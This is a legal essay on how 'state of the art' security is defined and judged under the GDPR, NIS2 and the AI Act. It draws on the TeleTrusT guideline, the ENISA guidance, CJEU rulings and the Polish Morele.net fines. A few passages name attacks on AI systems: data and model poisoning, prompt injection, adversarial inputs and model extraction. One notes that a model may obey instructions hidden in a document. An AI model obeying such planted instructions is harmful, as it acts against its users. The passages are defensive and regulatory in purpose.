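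The categories are also broad. TeleTrusT grades multi-factor authentication as one measure, although it includes both codes sent by text message and phishing-resistant hardware keys. The 2023 edition warns that these methods are not all equivalent and leaves each organisation to choose according to its protection needs. The guideline therefore strongly supports the argument that passwords alone are out of date, but it is much less help to the logistics company that wants to know whether its text-message codes are still good enough.

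TeleTrusT deliberately leaves out cost and lets each organisation judge it, because whether a measure is worth its price depends on what the organisation has to protect. Readers of the 2023 English edition may miss this, because the omitted test is translated as a "performance audit". The German word in the 2018 edition is *Wirtschaftlichkeitsprüfung*, a test of whether a measure makes economic sense.

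CyberCompare, a TeleTrusT member, helps businesses buy security products. Its newsletter *Marktkommentar #33* welcomes the 2025 edition as a way to justify a security budget, but asks when the document helps anyone decide, since every organisation must still weigh its own needs against the costs. The guideline probably helps with the first half of the legal test, which is identifying the techniques an organisation has to consider. The organisation must work out the rest itself.

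### What entered the list

The 2018 edition had 20 technical measures and the 2023 edition had 30. TeleTrusT merged two entries on passwords into one, added eleven new measures, and dropped no technical topics.

The 2025 edition came out in June 2025, according to *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co. The new edition kept the core measures, including multi-factor authentication and encryption. In the table, the 2023 column is based on a comparison of the headings in the 2018 and 2023 editions, and the 2025 column is based on Clyde & Co's summary.

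| | New by 2023 | New or more prominent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Authentication methods in general, server hardening, endpoint detection and response, web isolation, central analysis of security logs, confidential computing, sandboxes for suspicious files, threat intelligence, protection of administrators' systems, monitoring of user directories, network segmentation | Zero trust architecture, protection of AI systems against model poisoning and prompt injection, integrated protection for cloud applications |
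| Organisational | Patch management, information security risk management, certification of staff, dealing with providers, security management systems, protection of privileged accounts, dark web monitoring, lists of software components | Business continuity, crisis management, staff awareness, supplier risk |

Some of these topics are older than the table suggests. For example, the 2018 edition already covered risk management in a longer entry on processes. The 2023 edition had entries on confidential computing and on protecting web applications, although Clyde & Co presents confidential computing and web application firewalls as part of the shift in 2025.

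The guideline includes confidential computing, the hardware-protected computation that the hospital group was considering. This strengthens the case that confidential computing is state of the art on the German scale.

The list has grown in scope as well as length. CyberCompare puts the 2025 edition at about 140 pages and notes that some of its recommendations, such as dark web monitoring, go far beyond what cyber insurers usually demand and beyond the controls in ISO/IEC 27002, a widely used catalogue of security measures. The length of an entry is not a measure of its importance. Penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, get a single sentence, and CyberCompare suspects that the industry has not agreed on what to write about them.

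Editions matter when a dispute concerns a past date. If a company suffered a breach in March 2025, its lawyers can point to the 2023 edition, which was current at the time. The other side can still use the edition published that June, because a measure that experts had described and graded by then was very likely already on sale in March.

### Binding detail under NIS2

Article 21(2) of NIS2 lists ten subjects in little detail. The Commission added detail for some digital businesses in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 of 17 October 2024. Unlike the directive, the regulation applies directly, and it covers cloud and data centre providers, content delivery networks, domain name services, companies that manage other firms' IT or security, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks, and trust service providers such as issuers of electronic signatures.

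The regulation applies to the hospital group's cloud provider but not to the group itself. The provider has to work through an annex with 13 titles, from risk management to physical security, while the hospital group has only the general duty in national law.

Much of the annex concerns organisation. The first title requires a security policy that names roles and responsibilities, commits the necessary staff and money, lists the records to keep and shows the date management approved it. Ten more policies on specific topics are compulsory, though a company may put them all in one document. The technical requirements often leave room for judgement. Multi-factor authentication is required "where appropriate", depending on how sensitive the system is. Companies must also review their rules on cryptography at planned intervals, taking into account the state of the art in cryptography, so even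 this detailed regulation uses the open phrase for a subject that changes quickly.

Some of the regulation's requirements apply only "where appropriate", "where applicable" or "to the extent feasible". Under Article 2(2), a company that decides not to apply one of these requirements must document its reasoning in a comprehensible way.

Suppose the cloud provider has an old monitoring system that accepts only passwords. It sits on an isolated network, holds no customer data and is due for replacement in six months. The provider may well be right that a second factor is not worth adding. If it has documented its reasons, an inspector can challenge them. If it never considered the system, it has broken the duty to document, even though the risk was small. Written reasons do not excuse skipping a requirement that lacks one of these qualifiers.

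In June 2025 ENISA published a guide to the annex, *Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025). It reprints each requirement and adds advice, examples of evidence and sometimes a few tips. It suggests that employees acknowledge the security policy with a signature or a click. An organisation chart can serve as evidence for two requirements, because it shows who is responsible for what and whether the company has separated duties that one person should not combine.

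This guide is not binding. Moulinos and Theocharidou say that a company can follow all of it and still fall short of the regulation, or meet the regulation in some other way. They also call it "a very strict approach" for an authority to demand every piece of evidence they list. The guide comes with a spreadsheet that matches the requirements to ISO/IEC 27001 and other standards, but a match means only that the two texts deal with the same subject, so a company with an ISO certificate still has to check for gaps. In its announcement of the guide, ENISA advises companies to consult their national authority first, because that authority supervises them.

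The ENISA guide and the TeleTrusT guideline complement each other. ENISA gives technology-neutral advice and concentrates on how to show that a requirement is in place. TeleTrusT compares technologies but leaves readers to work out how to show this. A cloud provider could use both to choose a login method and then defend the choice.

Germany has also tried a middle way between private advice and regulation. Under the pre-2025 BSIG, an industry could propose its own security standard for critical infrastructure, and the cybersecurity agency decided whether to approve it. The agency's draft instructions told industries to define the standard's scope and objectives, assess the threats in their sector, analyse the risks and derive suitable measures. The water industry obtained the first approval on 1 August 2017. Official approval gives a water company more legal certainty than an association's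 opinion can. But TeleTrusT complained in both the 2018 and 2023 editions that nobody could tell which criteria the industry had used to select the measures or which criteria the agency had used to approve them.

### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The AI Act relies on a more formal procedure. The Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC. A committee drafts it, circulates it for comment and revises it, and the national standards bodies then vote on it. The Commission checks whether the result fits the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to conform to the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them.

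Under the presumption, a provider shows that it followed the standard, and an authority that disagrees must explain what is wrong. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then explain why their defences against poisoned training data amount to "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity.

The relevant text for cybersecurity is prEN 18282, which CEN and CENELEC sent to their members for enquiry, the comment stage, in May 2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), carries a warning that it may change and is not yet a European Standard. Providers can use it to prepare, but it creates no presumption of conformity.

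Its purpose is to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the paragraph on cybersecurity. It deals with five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with pre-trained components
- adversarial inputs, designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract secrets such as training data or the model's parameters
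- flaws in the model itself

For each of them, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve an attack and to limit its consequences. It also has chapters on identifying threats, testing and documentation, and a short part on generative AI.

The draft excludes conventional IT security, which CEN-CENELEC treats as necessary but leaves to other standards. It covers an attacker who reconstructs a model by sending it thousands of queries, but probably not one who copies the model's files with an administrator's stolen password. The draft does not settle whether Article 8(1) covers ordinary measures such as hardware keys. A provider that fully followed the draft would have a presumption of conformity for its AI-specific defences, but not for its conventional IT security.

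This matters because defences inside the model are often the weaker part. In 2023 researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre warned in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* that the state of the art in securing AI models has limits. They thought that some AI technologies were not ready for high-risk uses unless providers dealt with their security weaknesses, and that for some emerging ones, no protection of the model alone would satisfy the Act. They advised assessing the risks of the whole system and combining AI-specific defences with established security practice. For instance, if nobody can reliably stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in a document, the provider can restrict who may upload documents and have a person approve the model's actions.

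One of the draft's guiding principles takes a similar approach. Because AI security techniques are not equally mature for every system, a provider may use alternatives where a technique is "not reasonably attainable" if it justifies them in the technical documentation. This resembles the duty to document in the NIS2 regulation. The wording could also make cost relevant again, since a provider might argue that a very expensive technique is not reasonably attainable for a company of its size. It is unclear whether the Commission, which has to approve the standard, would accept that wording.

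### How much certainty the documents give

| Document | Legal force | Effect of following it | Effect of departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleTrusT guideline | None | Evidence that the measures were recognised at the time | No breach in itself, but an opponent may ask for the reason |
| Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 | Binding on the businesses it covers | Compliance with the detailed requirements | A breach, unless the requirement is conditional and the company has documented good reasons |
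| Moulinos and Theocharidou's guidance | None | Helpful evidence, but no proof of compliance | No breach, if the company meets the requirement in another way |
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Voluntary | Presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers | The provider must show compliance by other means |

The TeleTrusT guideline has no legal force, but Clyde & Co reports that auditors, buyers and supervisors often refer to it. The law firm also expects courts and authorities to rely on such guidance when they judge security under the GDPR. That is a prediction, but a plausible one, since a judge with no technical training needs a starting point.

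The main objection to such lists is that an open clause exists to keep up with technology, while a written list is fixed once it is finished. In the TeleTrusT edition of May 2023, for example, the entry on disk encryption mentions approved products for Windows 7, 8 and 10 but doesn't mention Windows 11, which had been on sale since 2021. Microsoft had ended its last security updates for Windows 7 and 8.1 in January 2023. The entry on multi-factor authentication supports its case with a figure from a 2017 report. These details don't make the advice wrong, since disk encryption was as sensible on Windows 11 as on Windows 7, but they show that parts of a text can pass from one edition to the next without close review.

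According to its *State of the art* page, TeleTrusT plans a new edition of its guideline every two years, with smaller additions in between. It avoids some of this revision by referring to sources that others update. For encryption methods and key lengths, the guideline refers readers to the German cybersecurity agency's technical guideline, which recommends how long each may remain in use. Moulinos and Theocharidou call their own text a living document and want regular reviews, mainly because the standards it refers to keep changing.

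Outdated entries in non-binding guidance also do fairly little harm, because an opponent can point this out and the entry then loses its value as evidence. Harmonised standards carry a bigger risk because the presumption continues until the Commission withdraws or restricts the reference in the Official Journal. They are also slow to write. The cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry stage more than a year after the Commission's deadline for the finished standards. If a new attack defeats one of the listed defences, a provider's system could still be presumed secure for some time after people in the field know it is not.

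How serious this is depends on what the standard requires. A standard that prescribed one particular filter for poisoned data would become outdated when the filter did. The draft of prEN 18282 largely requires providers to identify the threats relevant to their system, choose measures and test them at certain points in the system's life. A provider that does this honestly in 2029 should find the attacks that are current then. However, this approach gives providers less certainty, because an authority can question whether they looked hard enough.

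The second objection concerns the 34 contributors TeleTrusT names for the 2023 edition. Most work for companies that sell security products, consulting or testing, two are at law firms, and one is at a university. None is listed under a hospital, bank, energy company or public authority, the kinds of organisation that have to pay for the measures. The current list on TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"* is similar.

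Vendors' participation might influence the guideline's contents. The 2018 edition had no entry on endpoint detection and response and no contributor from CrowdStrike, one of the best-known sellers of that software. The 2023 edition had the entry and two CrowdStrike contributors. The technique spread widely in those years, and a guideline without it would have looked odd, so the change is not evidence of bias. But it shows why a company that receives the guideline together with a sales offer may be suspicious.

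TeleTrusT argues, in a press release carried by PresseBox, that the law provides no method and that the task must be left to experts, especially in a fast-moving market. This argument has some merit, because those who know which products work are mostly those who build, sell or test them, and a ministry writing its own list would have to consult them anyway. Anonymous grading and public discussion of the drafts also make it harder for one company to push its product through, and competitors have an incentive to object to each other's exaggerations.

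They have less reason to object to a longer list, since all of them can gain from it. Anonymity does not correct this, and neither does the definition, which draws measures from "the trade in goods and services". Measures that nobody sells are easy to overlook. The 30 technical measures in the 2023 edition do not include deleting data that an organisation no longer needs, although deletion costs little and prevents later theft of the data. TeleTrusT may have left it out because the GDPR limits storage in a separate provision. Still, a security lead who worked only from the list could spend a large sum protecting ten years of old patient files that the hospital should have deleted.

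## Showing a court that the measures were appropriate

Guidelines and standards help an organisation choose its security measures. If those measures fail and somebody sues, a judge has to decide whether they were appropriate. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained how judges should do this in December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note, describes the ruling as the Court's first specifically on the GDPR's security requirements.

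### The hack of the Bulgarian tax agency

The CJEU's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, arose from the hack of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, which the media revealed on 15 July 2019. The hack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. The claimant in this case asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that somebody might misuse her data in future, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. If everyone affected had won the same amount, the agency would have owed more than €3 billion.

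The agency submitted documents meant to prove that it had taken all necessary precautions before the attack and had limited the damage afterwards. It also argued that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by people who were not its employees. In November 2020 the Administrative Court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because the claimant had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred five questions to the CJEU.

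When a national court refers a case to the CJEU, the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court. It therefore did not decide whether the agency's security was good enough. The judgment sets out how national courts should decide this, and its reasoning applies to any organisation that handles personal data.

### What a breach proves

In answer to the Bulgarian judges, the CJEU held that a successful hack is not enough to show that the security measures were inappropriate. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", and the Court inferred from this that the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and "in no way purports to eliminate" it. Recital 83 also refers to mitigating risks. In addition, the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that their measures comply, which they could not do after a breach if every breach automatically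 proved non-compliance.

The duty is still demanding. In paragraph 30 the Court described the duty's aim as avoiding any breach "in so far as it is at all possible". This phrase is better understood as describing what the measures are for, because the same paragraph requires judges to assess them against all the criteria in the GDPR, which include cost. Taken alone, the phrase could oblige a company to buy every protection on the market.

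Six weeks later, the CJEU held in MediaMarktSaturn (C-687/21) that a breach can still be evidence of inadequate measures, since it may result from negligence or poor organisation. Staff at a German electronics shop had handed papers containing a customer's personal data to the wrong person. This mistake was not enough by itself to prove that the shop's measures were inadequate, and the German court also had to consider everything the shop put forward in its defence.

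The German court in that case had suggested that the shop could have prevented the mistake cheaply by keeping contract papers away from the collection counter. An organisation can lose because of how its staff handle paper, even if its encryption is excellent.

### Risk first, then measures

In paragraph 42 of the Bulgarian judgment, the CJEU divided the assessment into two stages:

1. The court identifies the risks of a breach that the processing creates, and the possible consequences for people's rights and freedoms. It has to look at how likely and how severe these risks are in the actual case.
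2. The court checks whether the measures fit those risks. Here it weighs the state of the art, what the measures cost, and what the organisation does with the data and why.

A court considers the state of the art only at the second stage, so both sides have to connect the technology to a risk. It is not enough for a claimant to name a better product that the organisation did not buy, or for the organisation to show that its products were modern.

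Suppose the hospital group with two million patient records had protected its administrators' logins with codes sent by text message. In November 2026 an attacker sends an administrator a link to a fake login page. The administrator enters the password and the code, and the attacker uses both within seconds to log in, then steals the records.

At the first stage, a court would probably find a serious risk, because forty people could reach the records from home, fake login pages are a common form of attack, and somebody whose diagnosis leaks can lose a job or a relationship. At the second stage, the court would compare the text-message codes with the alternatives available to the hospital. Hardware keys for all forty administrators would have cost about €4,000 and would have stopped this attack, so the hospital would need a very good reason for not having them.

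If the same login had protected only the canteen's list of staff lunch orders, with no allergies or other health data, the risk would have been much smaller. Text-message codes would very likely have been enough, even though the same technology was available.

### Judges must look at what was done

The CJEU accepted that the controller has "some discretion" in choosing its measures, but it also held that a national court must be able to evaluate the controller's assessment and satisfy itself that the measures provide appropriate security. The most natural way to reconcile these two statements is to let the controller choose between measures that each fit the risk, while the court decides whether the chosen measures fit.

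The court must analyse the nature and content of the measures, how the controller applied them, and their practical effects on security (paragraph 46). It must not confine itself to how the controller intended to meet its obligations.

Many compliance files consist mainly of policies. A policy may require the IT department to install critical updates within seven days. If the server logs show that an update was missing for five months, that policy is evidence against the organisation, because it shows that the organisation knew what it should have done. Under Article 32(3), an approved certification can help to show compliance, but a court still has to look at the particular system that the attacker entered.

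### Who has to prove it

The Sofia court had dismissed the claim because the claimant had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. But the CJEU held that, in an action for damages, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. It relied mainly on the principle of accountability in Article 5(2), which requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, including security.

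The Court also gave two practical reasons. Controllers have more incentive to prevent breaches if they know they will have to justify their measures. And the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if the people affected, such as taxpayers who cannot inspect the tax agency's servers, had to prove that the security was poor.

Under paragraph 57 of the judgment, the controller must prove that its controls were appropriate. Some commentary gets this wrong. The law firm Goodwin, for example, told its clients that a complainant must show both the breach and the organisation's failure to implement appropriate controls. A company that followed this summary might keep too few records, and the gaps would count against it in court.

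A breach does not by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate, but the controller bears the burden of proving that they were appropriate. A controller that has kept no evidence will therefore probably lose on this issue, even if its security was reasonable. With good evidence, a controller can defend itself even after a disastrous breach.

The claimant must still prove that the infringement caused actual damage. Fear of future misuse can be enough, but the national court has to check that the fear is well founded in the circumstances. In MediaMarktSaturn the CJEU added that compensation is meant to make good the loss, not to punish, so the seriousness of the infringement does not affect the amount. If the harm is the same, a company whose encryption was fifteen years out of date owes a claimant no more than one that narrowly missed the standard.

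The agency's argument about outside attackers also failed. Under Article 82(3), a controller escapes liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The CJEU noted that the legislature had added the words "in any way" during the legislative process, and it read the exemption strictly. An attack by criminals does not by itself exempt a controller, which is still responsible if its own failure to comply with the GDPR made the attack possible.

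A controller with weak security can still argue that the weakness made no difference. If the attacker reached the hospital's records through an unknown flaw in the database software, without logging in, better login protection would not have helped. The hospital has to prove this, however, and to reconstruct what the attacker did it will need reliable logs, which organisations with poor security often lack.

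Ius Laboris' *Employers liable for employees' GDPR errors* (2024) reports another judgment, in which the CJEU held that controllers must ensure that their employees follow instructions and cannot escape liability by blaming an employee's error. The hospital therefore could not defend itself by saying that its administrator should have recognised the fake login page.

All of these rulings concern the GDPR. The security duty in NIS2 is worded very similarly, so a court would probably assess risk and measures in the same two stages. It is less certain who would bear the burden of proof, because Article 21 of NIS2 contains no principle of accountability like the one the Court relied on.

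### What an expert can and cannot settle

Most judges cannot tell from a configuration file whether a server was secure. The Bulgarian court therefore asked whether an expert's report was a "necessary and sufficient" means of proof, and the CJEU held that it was neither.

The GDPR has no rules on expert evidence, so each Member State applies its own. But national rules must not make it excessively difficult for people to exercise their rights under EU law. A rule that made judges order an expert's report in every case would be liable to break this principle, because the report may be unnecessary. The Court gave an example from the Bulgarian government, in which an independent authority has already reviewed the organisation's data protection measures. That review has to be recent, since the GDPR requires controllers to review their measures and update them where necessary. An inspection from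 2022 would be weak evidence about a hospital's login system in late 2026.

A judge also cannot automatically conclude from a favourable report that the measures were appropriate. The people affected have a right to an effective remedy, which requires an impartial court to make its own objective assessment.

An expert can explain how an attacker gets past text-message codes, what the alternatives cost and how widely hospitals use them. But whether the remaining risk to two million patients was acceptable is a legal question, on which the expert's opinion has no special authority.

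A lawyer can use TeleTrusT's guideline to show, without paying for a new report, that multi-factor authentication was state of the art years before the breach. The guideline does not grade text-message codes separately, so the parties would still need an expert on those.

### "State of the art" remains undefined

The CJEU used the phrase "state of the art" when it summarised Article 32 and again when it set out the two stages, but it did not define it. It neither adopted nor rejected the Advocate General's limit of what is "reasonably possible". SCL reported that the Advocate General wanted courts to weigh the controller's technological capacity, but the Court's list of factors omits this. A small organisation can still rely on the cost of a measure, but it would be risky to argue that its staff did not know how to use a better one.

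The CJEU confirmed that Articles 24 and 32 have a single EU meaning, so a German company cannot expect a court in Sofia or Lisbon to treat the three-tier scale as law. Until the CJEU settles that meaning, national courts have to work it out from the evidence in each case, and two courts may well reach different conclusions about the same technology.

A later case, which went a little further, began on 1 August 2018, when an unidentified user of the Romanian marketplace publi24.ro posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A first court awarded her €7,000, a second found for the company, and a third asked the CJEU for guidance, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case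 C-492/23* (2025).

The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its more important cases, held that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement and had to take appropriate security measures against unlawful copying. It also confirmed the Bulgarian ruling, holding that the advertisement's spread did not by itself prove that Russmedia's measures were inadequate.

Paragraph 122 of the CJEU's *Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press* (2025) requires a controller to consider all technical measures available at the current technical level that can block the copying of sensitive data published online. The Danish version uses the same words for "current technical level" as Article 32 does for "state of the art". The duty to take the state of the art into account therefore seems to require a controller to look at what is available before it decides. A marketplace that never investigated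 tools against automated copying would have trouble showing that it had looked, even if there were good reasons to reject all of them.

Paragraph 121 appears to demand more, since it refers to taking "all" technical and organisational measures to ensure security that can effectively prevent a loss of control over the data. No website can achieve this completely, because anyone who can see a photograph can take a screenshot of it. *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (Korpisaari, 2026) also points out that copying is easy, and finds that the Court left unclear which measures are sufficient or proportionate. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) reads the duty as one to prevent copying as far as possible, without strict liability. Paragraph 125 supports this reading, since it refers to blocking copies "as far as possible" and leaves the Romanian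 court to check whether Russmedia did so.

The Romanian court also has to choose the date at which to assess Russmedia's measures. The advertisement appeared in 2018, and tools against automated copying improved a great deal before the CJEU ruled in 2025. It would be unfair to judge the company by technology that did not exist when the advertisement was online, so it needs evidence of what it could have used in August 2018.

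### A copyright case from 2026

In July 2026 the Court used "state of the art" as a test in a copyright case. Parts of Anne Frank's manuscripts are under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037 but are in the public domain in Belgium and some other Member States. The publishers of a free online scholarly edition use geo-blocking to keep out visitors whose internet addresses are in the Netherlands. Readers there can get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. The copyright owner sued.

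In *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026), the CJEU had to decide whether geo-blocking was an "effective" technological measure under EU copyright law. It held that geo-blocking is effective if it is "state of the art", even though people can circumvent it. That phrase came from one of the Dutch Supreme Court's questions, not from the legal definition of an effective measure. The CJEU based its answer on the phrase without defining it and left the Dutch judges to decide whether the blocking met the test.

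The Court did explain how to assess effectiveness. Judges must consider technological development and the ways to get round a measure, and compare the costs and practical demands of the alternatives. Requiring a username and password would have protected the copyright better, but the Court did not insist on this because it would have deprived readers in Belgium of free access to a work that is in the public domain there. The website also asked visitors to declare which country they were in, but the Court held that this was not effective because it depended entirely on their honesty.

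The Anne Frank judgment gives defendants in security cases some support, because the Court again refused to treat a measure as inadequate merely on the ground that somebody can defeat it. But this copyright ruling makes state-of-the-art blocking sufficient, whereas under Article 32 the state of the art is one factor in deciding whether security fits the risk. The balance of interests also differs, since readers in Belgium had a legitimate interest in open access to the manuscripts and nobody has a comparable interest in open access to a hospital's patient records. The judgment would therefore give little support to a hospital defending a weak login.

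### The file a defendant needs

A controller that has to prove that its measures were appropriate needs to collect the evidence before a breach. Documents written afterwards are much less persuasive, because the other side will say that the organisation invented its reasons after the event. The table below lists the evidence that the controller should keep on file.

| Document | What it should show | Why it matters in court |
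|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Likely attackers and routes of attack, and what a breach would do to the people whose data are at stake | The court starts with the risks |
| Alternatives considered | Stronger measures that were available at the time, with a reason for rejecting each | The controller has to take the state of the art into account |
| Cost comparison | Price, staff time and disruption for each option, next to the risk it would remove | Article 32 names the costs of implementation |
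| Review record | Date of the last review, what had changed since the one before, and what the organisation decided | Controllers must review and update their measures where necessary |
| Test results | What the testers tried, what succeeded, and when the organisation fixed it | The court examines practical effects |
| Operating records | Logs, system settings, staff instructions and checks that staff follow them | The court examines how the controller applied its measures |

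The risk assessment is often the weakest document. Companies tend to assess risks to themselves, such as lost revenue or a week without email. Goodwin rightly advises them to consider the consequences for the people whose data they hold, and to explain how each measure addresses those consequences. If the hospital group's assessment stated that a stolen psychiatric record could be used to blackmail a patient, a judge could more easily understand why the hospital chose a particular level of protection. An entry such as "reputational damage: high" would not be much use for this purpose.

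The record of alternatives does not have to be long. In March 2026, the hospital could write half a page on hardware-protected computation, noting that two cloud companies offer it, that moving the database would cost about €400,000 and take eight months, that it would mainly protect against the cloud company's own staff, and that the hospital already encrypts the most sensitive fields with keys those staff cannot reach. The record should also name who made the decision and set a date to review it. A judge might disagree with the conclusion, but could see that the hospital had considered the technique and weighed its cost against a specific risk.

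*Copyright and geo-blocking*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, advises publishers to compare their blocking periodically with current methods of circumvention, because a measure has to be state of the art whenever they use it, not only when they install it. A hospital should review its logins in the same way. If its last review was in 2021 and criminals have since learned to intercept text-message codes on a large scale, the record of that review is mostly evidence that the hospital has not checked since.

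Test results can also hurt the defendant. If testers got into the patient database in January and the hospital had still not closed the gap when criminals used it in June, the testers' report may be the most damaging document in the case. Avoiding tests for this reason would still be a mistake, because Article 32 lists regular testing among the measures an organisation should take where appropriate, and a hospital without any results would have little evidence that its security worked.

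## How data protection authorities have applied the standard

Data protection authorities see many more security failures than civil courts do, because controllers must report most personal data breaches to the authorities, while a court examines a company's security only when somebody sues. The authorities can also fine a company even if no customer claims damages. The maximum fine for breaking Article 32 of the GDPR is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both figures double if the company also broke the principle of confidentiality in Article 5.

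To justify a fine, an authority has to say which measures the company should have had. Poland is a useful example because companies there have challenged several fines up to the Supreme Administrative Court, and judges have disagreed about how much a regulator has to prove.

### The breach at Morele.net

Morele.net runs a network of Polish online shops. In 2018 somebody broke into its systems and took the names, phone numbers, email addresses and delivery addresses of about 2.2 million customers. Some 35,000 of them had applied to pay in instalments. Their applications, which also leaked, included national identity numbers, income, household living costs, marital status and maintenance obligations, according to the EDPB's *Polish DPA imposes €645,000 fine for insufficient organisational and technical safeguards* (2019).

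Morele learned of the breach from its customers. They had received text messages that appeared to come from the shop, asked for an extra payment and linked to a fake payment page. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the hackers demanded a ransom and that the data went on sale online after Morele refused to pay. *High fine imposed by the Polish Data Protection Authority* (2019), a note by the law firm CMS, reports that Morele then added safeguards, but that these did not prevent a second, smaller breach a month later.

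On 10 September 2019 Poland's Personal Data Protection Office (UODO) fined Morele PLN 2,830,410, then roughly €650,000, mainly because the company had no two-factor login for the systems that held customer data and had failed to notice increased network traffic for four months. The authority gave Morele credit for cooperating and for its clean record, but held that a business that handles data professionally must meet stricter requirements. Because so many people were affected, it also refused to treat the short duration of the infringement as a mitigating factor.

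### What the authority counted as state of the art

The GDPR does not define "state of the art", so the authority relied on published guidance. According to IAPP, it treated ISO standards as a reliable benchmark, including those not published in Polish. It also used guidance from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, the US standards agency NIST, and the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to web applications.

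In assessing Morele's login security, the authority relied on OWASP's 2017 list and an ENISA guide for small and medium-sized businesses, both of which strongly recommended two-factor authentication for systems that process personal data. Since the ENISA guide recommended the measure even to small firms, Morele, a retailer with 2.2 million customers, could hardly argue that it was too advanced.

The authority accepted that Morele had monitored its protections against known vulnerabilities, but the company had not asked whether its measures as a whole were good enough for the amount of data it held.

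None of these documents binds a Polish retailer, but they were public and Morele could have read them before the attack. They are limited as evidence because they show what experts favour, but not how many comparable shops had adopted the recommended measures by 2018 or what those measures would have cost Morele.

The decision also seems inconsistent about how much security the law requires. IAPP reports that the authority accepted that no company can eliminate risk. But CMS reports that the authority treated Morele's failure to "eliminate the risk" of damage as an aggravating circumstance when it set the fine. That second position would be hard to defend after the CJEU's 2023 ruling in the Bulgarian tax agency case.

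### Whether a regulator needs an expert

On 3 September 2020 the Voivodeship Administrative Court in Warsaw, the court of first instance for such cases, dismissed Morele's challenge, as UODO's *Court dismissed an appeal against the decision of the President* (2020) reports. On 9 February 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned UODO's decision, including the fine.

The dispute was about expert evidence. During the original proceedings, Morele had asked the authority to appoint an independent expert to establish what security was standard among online retailers of similar size and whether Morele's measures met it. The authority refused and assessed the measures itself. The Supreme Administrative Court doubted that the authority had the specialist knowledge to do this for such a large business, or that it had handled similar cases before.

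In a letter to the president of the court, the authority's president at the time argued that the ruling undermined the authority's independence, which EU law guarantees (Nowak, 2023). Nowak also cited almost 25 years of experience in inspecting computer systems, and inspection records showing that the authority's specialists had examined Morele's systems closely.

The argument from independence is weak, because independence protects a regulator from outside instructions but does not excuse it from proving its findings to a court. The argument from experience is better. The judges had said that the staff's knowledge concerned pre-GDPR law and so could not support a decision under Article 32. Nowak replies that on this logic nobody in Poland could have been an expert in 2019, because the GDPR was equally new to everyone. A person who understood login systems in 2017 still understood them after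 the law changed.

*Glosa do wyroku Naczelnego Sądu Administracyjnego w Warszawie z 9 lutego 2023* (2023), a commentary on the Polish Supreme Administrative Court's judgment of 9 February 2023, supports the view that a public authority should not assume it has expertise merely because of its status. It recommends that the data protection authority develop a proper method for its inspections, because without one the authority cannot answer the accusation that it treats controllers unequally.

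The expert question also involved an unstated disagreement about what to measure. The authority had asked what specialist bodies recommended. Morele wanted an expert to say what comparable retailers did, and the court thought their practice mattered. On the German three-tier scale, industry practice is evidence only of the lowest tier. It can help show that a measure was affordable and workable, but it should not be decisive.

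The court ruled that safeguards do not have to be effective in every case but must be appropriate to the assessed risk, according to Chambers' *DPA decisions imposing administrative fines annulled*. The CJEU reached much the same conclusion ten months later.

### The second fine

The authority reopened the case and again did not appoint an expert. Its staff instead wrote an analysis of Morele's security and put it in the file, where the company could respond to it. According to UODO's *The President of the Personal Data Protection Office again fined Morele.net company* (2024), the analysis found that Morele:

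- had left some of the data unencrypted, as the company admitted
- had no two-factor authentication
- had never assessed the risk of people logging in from a public network
- had no technical or organisational means of monitoring traffic and reacting to suspicious activity

Morele could not even say with certainty which data the attacker had taken.

On 17 January 2024 the authority imposed a new fine of PLN 3,819,960, about 35% more than the first. In *Morele.net’s Statement Regarding the UODO Communication*, the company argued that its safeguards had matched market practice in 2018 and that, more than five years later, only an outside expert could judge them impartially. It also objected to the higher fine because the facts had not changed and the Supreme Administrative Court had already rejected part of the case against it.

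It is debatable whether UODO had done what the Supreme Administrative Court wanted. UODO reads the 2023 judgment as letting it choose between appointing an expert and preparing an internal analysis. But Nowak quotes the judges as saying that the authority should have granted Morele's request for an expert, which suggests that it had less choice.

The Warsaw court accepted the authority's reading and upheld the new fine on 16 September 2024, according to UODO's *The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the complaint Morele.net against the decision* (2024). The court found that the authority had reconsidered the request for an expert and given sufficient reasons for refusing it, and that the authority employed people competent to assess security measures. The company acknowledges in *Morele.net Comments on UODO Communication* that the court also rejected the argument that the second fine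 could not exceed the first.

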